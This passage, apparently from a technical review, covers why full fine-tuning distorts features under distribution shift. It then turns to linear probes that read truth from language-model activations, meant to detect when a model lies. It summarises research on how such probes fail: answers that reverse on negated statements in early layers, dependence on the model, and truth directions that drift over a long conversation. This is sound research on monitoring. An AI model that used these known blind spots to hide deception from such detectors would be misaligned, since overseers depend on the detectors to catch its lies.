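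The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning changes the features unevenly. Suppose an input x has features Bx and the readout has weights v. Each gradient step on a training input x changes B by a multiple of vxᵀ, so the features of any input perpendicular to all the training inputs stay the same. The readout adapts to the changed features and no longer fits the unchanged ones. Training the readout first and then fine-tuning the whole network reduces the problem, because the features need to change less. This two-step method beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 10 points on the shifted data.

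The advantage of frozen features depends on their quality. Kumar and colleagues assume good pretrained features and a large shift. In Schott and colleagues' experiments, the shift was large but the frozen features did worse, probably because pretraining on photographs of objects does little to make a network encode the exact rotation of a robotic arm.

### Probes for truthfulness

A linear probe that could identify whether a language model represents a statement as true might help detect when the model is lying. It would have to work on statements unlike those it was trained on, since nobody can label every kind of lie in advance.

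In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2024) gave Llama models simple true and false statements about topics such as which country a city is in. In the larger models, true and false statements separated along a linear direction, and probes trained on one topic often worked on others. Moving the features along this direction could make a model treat a false statement as true, or the reverse.

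*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2024) argued that existing probes failed in basic ways. Probes trained on statements without "not" did poorly on negated versions of the same statements, whereas a probe that detected truth should handle both.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, offered an explanation with two directions. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The features are then approximately

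h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

where μ is an average, t_G is a general truth direction and t_P is a direction whose meaning reverses under negation. The product τp is an exclusive or, up to sign. It records whether the statement would be true without the "not", so it is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France".

Among affirmative statements p is always 1, so a probe trained only on them cannot separate t_G from t_P and may learn t_G + t_P. Among negated statements, true and false ones differ along t_G − t_P. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, this probe separates true from false negated statements by an amount proportional to ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖². When t_P is longer than t_G, this amount is negative and the probe reverses its answers.

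*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports such a reversal in some layers. Probes trained on the simplest affirmative facts were nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 means that every false statement ranks above every true one. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement. A likely reason is that early layers encode the association between, for example, Paris and France before the network has combined it with the "not". A test on affirmative statements alone would have given no reason to prefer the middle layers.

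Results also depend on the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions whether the probes caused the failure on negation. It trains probes on Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters using affirmative statements, then tests them on the negated versions. More capable models had more consistent truth directions, and probes trained on simple statements also carried over to question answering.

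A direction that works across topics may change its meaning within one conversation. Lampinen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations in Language Models Can Change Dramatically over a Conversation*, found that information on the factual side of a direction at the start of a conversation could be on the nonfactual side by the end. The changes mainly affected information related to the conversation's topic, while the representations of unrelated general facts stayed stable. Replaying a conversation written by a different model had a similar effect. The model may be representing what counts as true within the conversation, or the direction may never have stood for truth alone. Either way, a probe checked only on isolated statements could misclassify statements late in a long conversation.
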